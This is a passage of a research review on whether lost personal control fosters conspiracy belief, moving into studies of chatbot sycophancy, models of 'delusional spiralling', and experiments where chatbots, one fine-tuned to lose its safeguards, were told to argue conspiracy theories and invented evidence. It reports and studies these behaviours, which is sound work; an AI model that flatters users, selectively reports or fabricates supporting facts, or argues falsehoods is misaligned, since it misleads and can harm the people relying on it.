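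PsyPost's *Study reveals reduced sense of control boosts support for leaders using conspiratorial rhetoric* describes a related experiment that limited some participants' control during the session itself. Some of the 113 students chose their own seat and started when they liked, while the others sat where they were told and waited for permission. The students also recalled a pleasant event that they had or had not controlled. The researchers then measured support for hypothetical leaders, which is different from belief in a leader's conspiracy theory, since a voter may like a politician's confidence without accepting the theory.

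These positive results are a reason to keep testing particular groups and situations, but they don't re-establish the original claim that losing control makes people in general more conspiratorial.

### Whether the tasks were too weak

Defenders of the theory can reply that writing a few lines about a bad day barely affects anyone's sense of control. Bukowski and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 506 people in Poland. They compared three recall tasks from this literature and then measured how much control participants felt they had over their lives in general. The table shows how the low-control version of each task differed from the high-control version.

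| Event to recall | Where researchers used the task | Lower general sense of control? | More negative emotion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any event | Whitson and Galinsky; most studies by Stojanov and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Pleasant event | Kay and colleagues; Hoogeveen and colleagues | No | No |
| Unpleasant event | Van Elk and Lodder, conspiracy experiment | Yes | Yes |

The failed replication on belief in God can't show what a loss of control does, because its task didn't lower people's general sense of control. Recalling a pleasant event left that sense unchanged in Poland, as it had in the Netherlands and the United States. The original study by Kay's team has the same weakness, since it also used a pleasant event, although the task did seem to lower control in the team's separate pilot study.

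The reply is weaker for the conspiracy studies. In study 1, Stojanov and colleagues used a task worded almost exactly like Whitson and Galinsky's. It lowered perceived control by a fair amount, but belief in conspiracy theories did not rise. Studies 3 to 6 used the same task without checking whether it lowered perceived control, so their results are a little harder to interpret. Control may have to fall further before people compensate, but then the early experiments, which used equally mild tasks, could not have been detecting compensation either.

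Bukowski and colleagues object more specifically that different tasks may threaten different things. Recalling a lucky event suggests to people that the world is random, and might lead them to look for order in God or government. Recalling a failure suggests to them that they are ineffective, and might lead them to blame someone. The researchers add that most of the failed replications changed either the task or the outcome measure, so few repeated an earlier experiment exactly. This is a fair reason not to treat all the null results as interchangeable, but it matters less for study 1, which combined the original task with a better measure of conspiracy belief.

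The tasks also produced less helplessness than intended. Bukowski and colleagues analysed 627 memories from earlier studies and found that 34% of people in the low-control condition described actively trying to change the situation, and 21% described a happy ending. A participant who writes about missing a train and then talking her way onto the next one may finish the task feeling fairly capable.

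Another possibility is that recall tasks backfire when people struggle to think of an example. In the study by Hoogeveen and colleagues, 70 people said they could not recall a suitable event. Excluding them did not change the result, and neither did adjusting for how long people spent on the task.

### Whether online participants were paying attention

People who fill in surveys for money may click through without reading, which would make any real effect harder to see. Stojanov and colleagues tried to catch this with a question that told participants which answer to select. In study 6, they excluded the 74 of 605 participants who chose the wrong answer.

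The data contain better evidence that people were paying attention. In study 1, what participants wrote about affected their answers on the control questionnaire a few minutes later. Those answers were related to their conspiracy beliefs in the direction earlier studies had found. Random clicking would produce neither result. The meta-analysis by Stojanov and Halberstadt also found no difference between types of sample. Inattention probably weakened some results slightly, but it does not explain well why the effect disappeared.

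### Control or bad mood

A manipulation check can show that people felt less in control, but it can't rule out other changes, the most obvious being mood. *Lacking Control* (2011), a short article on two experiments, reported that people who lacked control in negative circumstances were more likely to see patterns that were not there. In positive circumstances, people who lacked control saw many fewer images than people with full control. If lost control itself made people see patterns, the effect should not reverse when the event is pleasant.

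Control and mood also overlapped in the Polish experiment. People who recalled any uncontrollable event were in a worse mood afterwards than before, by about half a standard deviation, and felt more tired. None of the three tasks in the table above isolates control, because the two that lowered people's general sense of control also produced more negative emotion, and the one that kept emotions equal did not lower control.

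In the early studies that reported an effect, the cause may have been feeling bad rather than lacking control. Whitson and Galinsky anticipated part of this problem and had raters compare how threatening the events the two groups wrote about were. But the raters could judge only what people wrote, and an event may feel worse to relive if you could do nothing about it.

Threat may also increase conspiracy belief through a process that has little to do with personal control. In *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs*, Mao, Zeng and colleagues used the threat of a monkeypox virus in an experiment in China. They traced the link between threat and belief in plots by other groups to a stronger tendency to see intention behind events. Since a dangerous virus frightens people and also makes them less able to protect themselves, the result can't be attributed to lost control alone.

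Mood doesn't explain the null results. A task that makes people feel both worse and less in control should raise belief in conspiracy theories if either feeling increases it, unless the two effects cancel out. Belief did not rise in the studies by Stojanov and colleagues, so these failures are evidence against a strong short-term effect of either bad mood or lost control, at least at the levels a writing task produces.

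### Brief and lasting loss of control

The most serious reply is that remembering helplessness for a few minutes differs in kind from living with it for months. The warehouse worker has no job, her applications may go unanswered and her savings may shrink, and no writing task comes close to that. Stojanov and colleagues accept this point, and say that prolonged loss of control might push people towards conspiracy theories even if a brief reminder does not.

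In both studies where Stojanov and colleagues measured general feelings of control, people who felt less in control believed more in conspiracies. Hoogeveen and colleagues note that general feelings of control were also related to pattern-seeking measures in four of the seven experiments by Van Elk and Lodder, although the experimental tasks had no effect. A lasting feeling of powerlessness could explain why these correlations appear even though the tasks had no effect, but so could the other explanations raised earlier, such as poverty or the effect of conspiracy theories on their believers.

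A manipulation check shows only whether a task lowered control in the short term, so it cannot settle whether losing control leads to conspiracy belief. Researchers cannot ethically take away people's jobs at random, so the evidence has to come from losses that happen anyway. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022), in *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs...*, found that tornado victims became more inclined to believe conspiracy theories about the weather, which gives some reason to look for such evidence. Studies like this involve a realistic threat but lack random assignment, and a tornado takes away much besides a person's sense of control.

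## Economic hardship, disasters and other real threats

Studies outside the laboratory tend to find more conspiracy belief among people facing hardship or danger. But real losses also bring fear, poverty and anger at whoever seems responsible, and there is often stronger evidence that these explain the belief than that lost control does.

### A lost referendum

The 2022 article by Stojanov and colleagues began with a dispute over Macedonia's name. Greece objected to the name because a Greek region shares it, and in June 2018 the two governments agreed on "North Macedonia". Opponents boycotted the referendum that September, believing that the change would fail if turnout stayed below 50%. They celebrated when turnout was 37%, but the government had declared the vote advisory and changed the name in February 2019.

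The researchers used surveys of the same people taken just after the referendum and a year later. They compared 61 opponents with 55 supporters on a seven-point scale of general conspiracy belief, which included the statement that "events on the news may not have actually happened". The opponents' average rose from 5.19 to 5.48, while the supporters' average barely changed (4.62 to 4.56). The rise among opponents was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the evidence that they changed more than supporters was borderline (p = 0.05, or 0.07 after adjusting for education and changes in emotion).

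The article converts the opponents' rise into an effect size (d) of 0.66, far above the near-zero average from experiments. That figure appears to come from a formula for comparing two separate groups, and that formula exaggerates a change within one group. The article's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about one point, so the 0.29-point rise is closer to 0.3 standard deviations.

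The survey also did not measure respondents' sense of control. The opponents had watched their government go ahead with the name change after a vote they thought had stopped it, and many people considered the referendum question manipulative. This could have made opponents trust official accounts less without making them feel less in charge of their own lives. The researchers add that theories about the name change had six months to spread among opponents.

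### Tornadoes and theories about the weather

The second study did measure control. More than 500 tornadoes struck the American Midwest in May 2019, and on 1 June the researchers surveyed 266 online workers in nine affected states. Participants reported how badly the tornadoes had affected them and how much control they had over their lives. They also rated general conspiracy statements, 15 well-known theories, and three claims about the weather, such as that governments control it to help some industries and hurt others.

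| Correlation with | General conspiracy belief | Well-known theories | Weather theories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sense of control | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.33 |
| How badly affected | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Low control was more closely linked to weather theories than to the other two kinds. Stojanov and colleagues suggest that people who lose control in one part of life look for order in that same part. This fits poorly with compensatory control theory, which holds that almost any source of order can make up for lost control. If they are right, the warehouse worker is more likely to suspect a plot behind the closure than to start doubting the moon landings. But storms also make people think and talk about the weather, which could produce the same pattern.

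The researchers then tested whether the storms affected beliefs by lowering people's sense of control. They found a significant effect of this kind only for weather theories, and it was small. Going by the correlations in the table and the −0.20 link between storm damage and control, it accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.52 link between being affected and believing weather theories. So even if low control does cause belief, roughly nine tenths of that link does not run through perceived control.

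The data do not support the claim in the article's highlights that tornado victims increased their belief in weather conspiracies. Nobody surveyed these people before the storms. When 152 of them answered again three months later, their average sense of control had risen slightly, from 2.81 to 2.91 on a four-point scale. Their average belief in weather conspiracies had fallen from 2.06 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). "Victims" is also a strong word for most of them, since their average rating of the storms' effect on them was 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 8.

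The better evidence is that people whose sense of control rose more over the three months also tended to lose more of their belief in weather theories. Because this compares each person with their earlier self, fixed differences such as upbringing can't explain the result. Something that changed over the summer still could. An insurance payment, for instance, could make someone feel more in control and also less angry at the authorities. The comparison also doesn't show which change came first. Stojanov and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their studies had random assignment or a neutral comparison group.

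### Poor economies and insecure lives

In the largest economic study, *Multinational data show that conspiracy beliefs are associated with the perception...*, Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues (2022) surveyed 6,723 people in 36 countries. People who thought their national economy was doing badly, or would do badly in future, were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Belief also tended to be lower in countries with a higher GDP per person. The GDP finding matters because a gloomy person might rate both the economy and the government harshly, but that person's mood does not change the country's GDP.

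*Multilevel analysis of COVID-19 vaccination intention* cites work by Drochon that found more conspiracy belief in countries with lower GDP and in those with greater income inequality. However, that comparison covers only 36 countries, and rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides money. *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?* (2025) notes that COVID-19 conspiracy theories were also more popular in more corrupt countries. National averages also cannot show that the believers are the people who are struggling.

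Experiments on inequality avoid some of these problems. *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?* describes a set in which researchers randomly assigned people to imagine high or low income inequality, and those who imagined high inequality endorsed conspiracy theories more. Biddlestone and colleagues, citing Salvador Casara, Suitner and Jetten (2022), explain that inequality increases *anomie*, the feeling that society's shared rules are breaking down, and that anomie makes conspiracy theories more appealing. Anomie is a judgement about society, so even a well-paid person with complete control over their own career can feel it.

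People with lower incomes believe more in conspiracy theories, but income may matter less than insecurity. Researchers distinguish *poverty*, which means having too little money, from *precarity*. *Retrospective Analysis of the Psychological Predictors of Public Health Support in Bulgarians* quotes Adam-Troian and colleagues' definition of precarity as a lasting subjective experience of insecurity under conditions of deprivation. For example, a pensioner on a small guaranteed income is poor but may feel secure, while a warehouse worker who expects a machine to replace her may feel insecure even though she is still being paid.

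According to *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs and...* (2025), Adam-Troian's team and a second team found that feeling financially insecure was probably a more important factor in conspiracy belief than actual income or social class. This fits the theory of lost control, since financial insecurity is partly a feeling that events could ruin you whatever you do. But both teams attributed their results to insecurity causing doubt, suspicion and distrust.

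### Whether hardship comes first

Most of these studies measured hardship and belief at the same time, so the belief could have come first. In a Dutch study, *Conspiracy beliefs prospectively predict health behavior and well-being during a pandemic*, Van Prooijen, Etienne and colleagues (2023) measured belief in four COVID-19 conspiracy theories in April 2020 and questioned 5,745 of the same people again in December. Those who had believed more in April were more likely to report in December that they had lost their job (332 people had) or some of their income. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, education and political orientation.

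Conspiracy beliefs could plausibly cost people money. They may be fired for refusing to follow workplace health rules, or lose the goodwill of colleagues by constantly talking about plots. Believers in the study were also more likely to say that people had cut off contact with them because of their opinions on the virus.

The study does not establish this, though. It did not adjust for job security, and people on temporary contracts may have been more suspicious in April and easier to dismiss by December. In addition, the question covered any job lost "during the pandemic", which had begun before the April survey. Some people may have lost their job in March and turned to conspiracy theories afterwards, which is the original hypothesis. The study does show that a correlation between unemployment and conspiracy belief is poor evidence that unemployment causes the belief.

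Hardship and belief in conspiracy theories may also have a common cause. People with less education, for instance, tend to have less secure jobs and may find it harder to judge whether a theory is plausible. Hardship and belief would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

### Low control compared with distrust, powerlessness and threat

If conspiracy beliefs mainly compensate for lost personal control, low control should be among their closest correlates. Two large meta-analyses make it possible to compare low control with other correlates. Bowes, Costello and Tasimi (2023) combined 170 studies with 158,473 participants and calculated a correlation for each of 52 traits and motives. The table compares some of their results with those of Biddlestone and colleagues, which are mostly given as the verbal labels used in that meta-analysis. Signs are reversed where necessary so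 that a positive number always means more conspiracy belief.

| What people report | Bowes and colleagues | Biddlestone and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low personal control | 0.17 (includes political control) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Low control over politics and society | Included above | Medium |
| Anxiety | 0.19 | Small to medium |
| Low trust | 0.26 | – |
| Powerlessness | 0.28 | Medium to large |
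| Anomie | 0.34 | Large to very large |
| Existential threat | 0.34 | – |
| Belief that the world is dangerous | 0.39 | Very large |
| Threat from other groups | 0.56 | – |

Low personal control comes last in both columns. The two estimates differ partly because Biddlestone and colleagues separated control over one's own life from control over politics and society, which they say earlier meta-analyses had mixed together. Their figure of 0.04 also comes from a model that included other motives. When they analysed low personal control by itself, the correlation was significant but only 0.06, which accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in belief. They conclude that conspiracy theories appeal to people who lack control over "socio-political reality, rather than everyday life".

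This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the theory. The warehouse worker's feeling that she can't get another job would be almost useless for predicting whether she believes in a plot. A better predictor would be her feeling that people like her have no say in what companies and governments do. But results vary a great deal between studies. The correlation in the tornado study was as strong as −0.33 for theories about the threat itself, and neither meta-analysis calculated a separate figure for such theories.

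A third meta-analysis, CREST's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates*, had similar results. Belief in conspiracy theories was most strongly linked to perceived discrimination, moderately linked to perceived threats and anomie, and only weakly linked to the need for control and relative deprivation (feeling worse off than others).

The ranking does not show which motives cause belief. In *Why do people believe in conspiracy theories?* (Dolan, 2024), Bowes said that about 90% of the 52 variables were significantly related to conspiracy belief, and that it was unclear whether even the strongest correlates cause it. Because so many variables correlate with conspiracy belief, one more correlation is weak support for any particular explanation of it.

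Some of the correlations may also be high because the questions overlap. A person who agrees that dangerous people are out to harm decent citizens has already accepted part of a typical conspiracy theory, and belief in a hidden elite implies powerlessness. Questions about one's own life overlap less with conspiracy theories, so their correlation may be lower partly because the overlap inflates it less.

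Biddlestone and colleagues found that threats from the outside world were correlated with conspiracy belief but had no significant effect on it in experiments. Distrust and threat correlate more strongly with conspiracy belief than personal control does, but these correlations are not yet evidence that raising distrust or threat would raise belief.

### Threat and the search for an enemy

In Jan-Willem van Prooijen's existential threat model (2020), any threat to people's security or way of life prompts them to make sense of what is happening, whether or not they feel a loss of personal control. According to Biddlestone and colleagues' summary of the model, this effort is most likely to end in a conspiracy theory when people's social surroundings point them to a hostile group. A flood victim may feel as helpless as the warehouse worker, but the worker has an employer, a developer and a city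 council to suspect.

*Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?* describes an experiment in which people waiting to take an exam endorsed more conspiracy theories about Jews than people waiting to hear a lecture, even though Jews had nothing to do with the exam. Anxiety probably made the exam group readier to accept a story about a familiar target of suspicion, although an exam also takes away some control, which may have contributed.

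Threat does not make every conspiracy theory more attractive. Biddlestone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between outside threats and conspiracy belief in studies relevant to COVID-19, compared with 0.20 in other studies. They attribute the weaker correlation to surveys about theories that the pandemic was a hoax or that someone had made the virus deliberately. People who were afraid of the virus had little reason to believe it was a hoax. So it probably matters whether a theory explains the threat or denies it. The theory that the warehouse closed because of a plot explains the worker's loss.

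Van Prooijen also disagrees with compensatory control theory, arguing that conspiracy theories do not reduce the threat and can become a new source of it, because believing in powerful plotters is frightening. This fear leads to more theorising, and perhaps to a general habit of suspicion.

The longitudinal studies by Liekefett, Christ and Becker test this disagreement most directly. According to Biddlestone and colleagues, they found that anxiety, dislike of uncertainty and a sense of existential threat led to more conspiracy belief, which then increased all three. This supports the view that conspiracy belief worsens distress rather than relieves it. But the studies were not experiments, so a run of frightening news could have raised participants' suspicion first and their anxiety later.

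Other evidence on well-being is mixed. In the Dutch panel, van Prooijen and colleagues found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs in April 2020 reported lower well-being in December. *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, by contrast, reports that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories was associated with benefits to well-being. One possible reason is that hardship makes people both unhappier and more suspicious, so a simple comparison of believers with non-believers could hide a real benefit. Another is that well-being covers more than anxiety, so a believer may find company or a sense of purpose and still sleep badly.

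### Distrust with good reason

All these explanations treat conspiracy belief as a reaction to an unpleasant state of mind, but hardship may also give people evidence for their distrust. Hornsey and colleagues conclude that difficult economic circumstances shape conspiracy beliefs and that distrust in such circumstances "might have a rational basis". In a country where officials take bribes and promised growth never arrives, someone who expects officials to lie will often be right. That person will score higher on a questionnaire about secret plots, especially if its statements are broad.

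This could explain why corruption, perceived discrimination and low trust all go with conspiracy belief. *Free from conspiracies* (2025) found that people who thought their society was less free were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about financial crises, after adjustment for age, gender and political orientation (standardised coefficient −0.14). The effect was modest, adding two percentage points to the variation the model explained. It could reflect experience of living under secretive institutions, or a suspicious outlook that affects both judgements.

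Reasonable distrust only partly explains belief in conspiracy theories. It can justify suspecting that a company hid its plans, but it doesn't justify certainty that the mayor planned the closure years ago, and it doesn't support theories that governments steer tornadoes. Distrust may make a conspiracy seem possible to people, and fear, a persuasive source or other believers may then convince them that it's real.

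If conspiracy belief comes from losing personal control, an illness or a storm should increase it about as much as a layoff that takes away the same amount of control. If it comes from distrust, it should rise mainly when an institution has behaved badly, even among people whose lives are going well. The two field studies by Stojanov and colleagues slightly favour the distrust explanation, because general conspiracy belief rose after a government overrode a boycott but was no higher just after the tornadoes than three months later. However, the studies used different countries, samples and intervals, and one did not measure control. A better test would follow workers from before a layoff, measure their trust in the employer separately from their sense of control, and compare closures that managers explained openly with closures they concealed.

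## How repeated agreement can strengthen a false belief

Hardship and distrust may make a conspiracy seem possible to someone, but neither involves a chatbot. The third claim in the chain is that a chatbot's agreement then strengthens the belief. Experiments with people test this directly, and a mathematical model shows how it could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly.

### Why chatbots agree too readily

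Companies build a chatbot by training a language model to predict text and then adjusting it to give answers that people like. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that this "preference model" scores highly, so the chatbot learns to agree with users if the raters preferred answers that did.

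Raters somewhat prefer answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons in which raters chose between answers, and scored the answers on 23 features. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and they usually preferred a correction to a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake.

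Even a slight preference for agreement can change a chatbot's behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training makes a chatbot agree with false claims more often if agreeing answers are over-represented among high-scoring ones. The increase is largest when the original model agreed about half the time. It almost disappears when the model nearly always agreed or nearly always disagreed, because there is then little variation for training to act on.

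OpenAI had this problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, these ratings probably weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model began "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and OpenAI started withdrawing it three days after launch. Users who tried it before launch had liked it, so those trials did not reveal the problem.

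Human ratings are only part of the explanation. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer that the prompt endorsed. They mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason, but every version with further training abandoned it more often. This habit appeared once the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. The chatbot may therefore agree with the warehouse worker either because her question states her theory or because she objects to a sceptical answer.

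*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes a commercial reason for chatbots to agree with users that would remain even if nobody rewarded agreement. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, a company can make a weak model look more reliable by keeping some answers close to what users already think. This result is theoretical and does not show that companies do so on purpose.

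Sycophancy is common but doesn't seem to be getting worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their main experiment, which gave users 63% more arguments for the view they leaned towards than against it.

### One round of conversation

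Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who talks to such a chatbot. The user is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she changes her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about its source. She wants to settle one yes-or-no question. The researchers use the safety of vaccines as their example, but the warehouse closure works equally well. Suppose that the true explanation is falling orders and the false one is a plot. Each round has four steps:

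1. The worker tells the chatbot which explanation she favours. She chooses at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 60% sure of a plot, she voices that theory 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts, such as whether the company's orders fell and whether a developer bought the lot next door. Each fact can point towards either explanation.
3. The chatbot picks one fact to report. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
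4. The worker updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. The chatbot has no information about which explanation is true and isn't designed to convince the user of either.

In the basic version of the model, the worker does not know about sycophancy, so she treats every reply as an honest, random selection from the facts. Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a conversation in which her belief in the false explanation grows. They call the spiral catastrophic if her confidence reaches 99% within 100 rounds, a level at which someone might act on the belief. The model applies to any false belief, including belief in a conspiracy theory.

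### How twelve replies lead to near-certainty

Each fact is weak evidence, with a 3/5 chance of pointing towards a plot if there was one and a 2/5 chance if there wasn't. A fact that points towards a plot is therefore 1.5 times as likely if there was one (3/5 divided by 2/5), so hearing it multiplies the odds of a plot by 1.5. A fact that points the other way divides the odds by 1.5.

The worker starts undecided, at 50%, which means odds of 1 to 1. One supportive reply raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. After that, only the number of supportive replies minus the number of opposing ones matters:

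| Net supportive replies | Odds of a plot | Belief in a plot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 11 | 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

If the chatbot were impartial, only two replies in five would point towards a plot, and the worker would have less than a 1% chance of ever seeing 12 more replies for a plot than against one. But with a sycophantic chatbot, her belief affects the evidence she receives. The surer she is of a plot, the more often she voices that theory, and the chatbot supports it every time she does.

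Once she is nearly sure of the plot theory, a little sycophancy is enough to keep her nearly sure. She now voices the theory in almost every round, so nearly all the sycophantic replies support it, as do 40% of the impartial ones. If π, the share of replies that are sycophantic, is above one sixth, more than half of all replies support the theory, and on average they make her more certain of it.

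Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put π between 50% and 70% for leading chatbots, well above the one-sixth threshold. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe the same measurements in more detail. They report that chatbots were sycophantic in 58% of cases but switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only about 15%. The 15% figure may be a better estimate of π, since the danger comes from support for false claims, and it would put real chatbots near the threshold. However, neither figure directly measures how often a chatbot invents evidence.

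Batista and Griffiths also analyse a mathematical model in which the chatbot generates examples as if the user's current guess were true, and the user mistakes them for independent evidence. Each user becomes surer of their guess, but the average belief in each hypothesis across many users does not change. A study that compared only average belief before and after the conversations could therefore miss the effect.

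### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. The rate of catastrophic spirals rose with π. Even at π = 0.1, it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot, although the model's rules imply a rate of about 3% at most. At π = 1, half of the users became 99% sure of the falsehood. The rest became sure of the truth, but only because the chatbot had echoed a correct guess.

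To test whether the damage came from the agreement or from the invented facts, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that makes up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, and one that reports only true facts but selects those that support that opinion. The table shows the rate of catastrophic spirals when a chatbot behaves the same way in every round. Chandra and colleagues report the 50% figure, and the other three are estimates from the model's rules.

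| Chatbot's behaviour | Catastrophic spirals |
| --- | --- |
| Reports a true fact at random | Under 1% |
| Reports the true fact that best supports the user | About 15% |
| Invents facts at random | About 23% |
| Invents facts that support the user | 50% |

Invented claims can mislead people even when they are random, but those that support the user's view do so about twice as often. A chatbot that never says anything false still does considerable harm, because it can choose which of two facts to mention. Even when there was no plot, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the facts suggests there was, so the chatbot can truthfully support the worker's theory in that share of the rounds in which she voices it. If it picked a fact at random, it would support her theory in 40% of them. It might, for example, mention the developer's purchase and leave out the fall in orders. Training chatbots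 to state only facts and cite their sources would therefore reduce the problem but not solve it.

As a second remedy, the researchers simulated warning users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. The informed user doesn't know how often it is, so she estimates that rate, π, from its replies while also trying to settle her question. The warning helped a great deal. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the paper's charts for informed users go up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for uninformed users.

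When π was between 0.1 and 0.5, informed users still had significantly more catastrophic spirals than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the agreement became easy to spot and the rate of spirals fell. These users still did not reach the truth, because they learned to ignore the unreliable chatbot and had no other source, so their confidence stayed close to 50%.

When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the rate of spiraling was still significantly above the impartial level for π of 0.2 or more. An informed user was more likely to spiral with the truthful chatbot than with the one that invented facts, probably because selected truths look more like honest reporting. But with 10,000 conversations per setting, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, and all these rates were below 1.5%. A small percentage of a billion users is still a great many people, as Chandra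 and colleagues point out, but the percentage applies only to people who start out undecided and then discuss one question for up to 100 rounds.

### How far the model applies to real people

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist sycophancy. This is a fair description of the informed user, but the uninformed one treats the hundredth agreeable reply as being as honest and informative as the first, whereas many real people might get suspicious or stop paying attention. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who consulted a sycophantic chatbot ended up less divided in their decisions, which they explain partly by users adjusting for its bias. But knowing about the bias is not always enough. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose delusional spirals made the news and continued even after the men began to suspect that their chatbots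 were flattering them.

The simulated replies are also simpler than real ones because each contains a single fact. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured the user's side but often raised arguments against it too. If the reasons are equally strong, a reply with three reasons to suspect a plot and two to doubt it should strengthen the warehouse worker's suspicion no more than a reply with one reason to suspect it.

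The user's initial belief matters even more. Few people are exactly undecided about a conspiracy theory, and sycophancy tends to strengthen whichever view they already favour. In the model, a user who starts 69% sure of a falsehood has about a 90% chance of a catastrophic spiral with a chatbot that always agrees. If she starts at 31%, the chance is about 10%, and at 16% it is below 1%, because she mostly voices the true explanation and the chatbot agrees with that. The model therefore gives little reason to think sycophancy would convert firm sceptics.

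The model also reduces the belief to one yes-or-no question, whereas a real theory can change as the conversation goes on. The model cannot represent a worker who first suspects her employer and may end up suspecting the whole city government.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the user has no source of information except the chatbot. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, examine this assumption in another mathematical model, in which people also tend somewhat to return to their original view. In this model, a false belief can become self-reinforcing only when the chatbot's echoing and the user's fondness for flattery together exceed a threshold. Strong, genuine outside evidence can reverse such a belief, but less effectively if the chatbot selects it. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their model to data from real users. In practice,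 outside sources might also make things worse, since the worker's former colleagues may share her theory and she may distrust the company's accounts.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using them. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This supports the existence of a feedback loop but does not prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Something the researchers could not measure, such as worsening sleep, might have affected the users' messages over time. Many of the participants also came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they are not typical users.

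Mehta and colleagues also found that, over whole conversations, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The simulations leave this out. The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it would drop the plot theory as soon as she did. A real chatbot may keep returning to the theory after she has begun to doubt it.

The simulated user in these spirals is not frightened or lonely, has not lost control of anything, and doesn't want the plot to be real. If the model is roughly right, someone could spiral without being psychologically vulnerable beforehand, and a chatbot's agreement could strengthen conspiracy beliefs even if losing control never does. The model alone also gives no reason to expect that losing control would amplify the effect of a chatbot's agreement. Under the model, two laid-off workers who started with the same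 belief and trusted the chatbot equally would run the same risk, however helpless either felt. To raise that risk, losing control would have to change one of those inputs, for instance by making a plot seem more likely from the start.

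## Experiments in which chatbots supported false beliefs

Experiments with real people show that a chatbot can increase belief in a conspiracy theory when researchers tell it to argue for that theory. The evidence is less direct for a chatbot that merely agrees with its user, as in the simulations, because researchers have tested such agreement mostly in guessing games, politics and personal quarrels.

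### Chatbots told to argue for a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a chatbot instructed to argue that the theory was true, which they call *bunking*, and half to one instructed to argue that it was false (*debunking*). Participants rated the theory again straight after the conversation.

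In studies 1, 2 and 4, the researchers instructed the chatbot to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert and persist if the conversation drifted. They also allowed it to invent evidence. Participants wrote about 120 words each, while the chatbot averaged 820 to 2,580 words, depending on the study.

The studies differed mainly in the chatbot they used. Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had lost its safeguards through further training. Study 2 used the standard version, and study 3 added a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Study 4 compared four leading models of the time. The table shows the average change in belief and how many of the bunking chatbot's supporting claims an automated fact-check rated false.

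| Study | Chatbot | Belief after bunking | Belief after debunking | False claims in bunking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 | GPT-4o with truth constraint | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
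| 4 | GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference to GPT-4o, which tried to promote the theory in 97% of bunking conversations with or without them.

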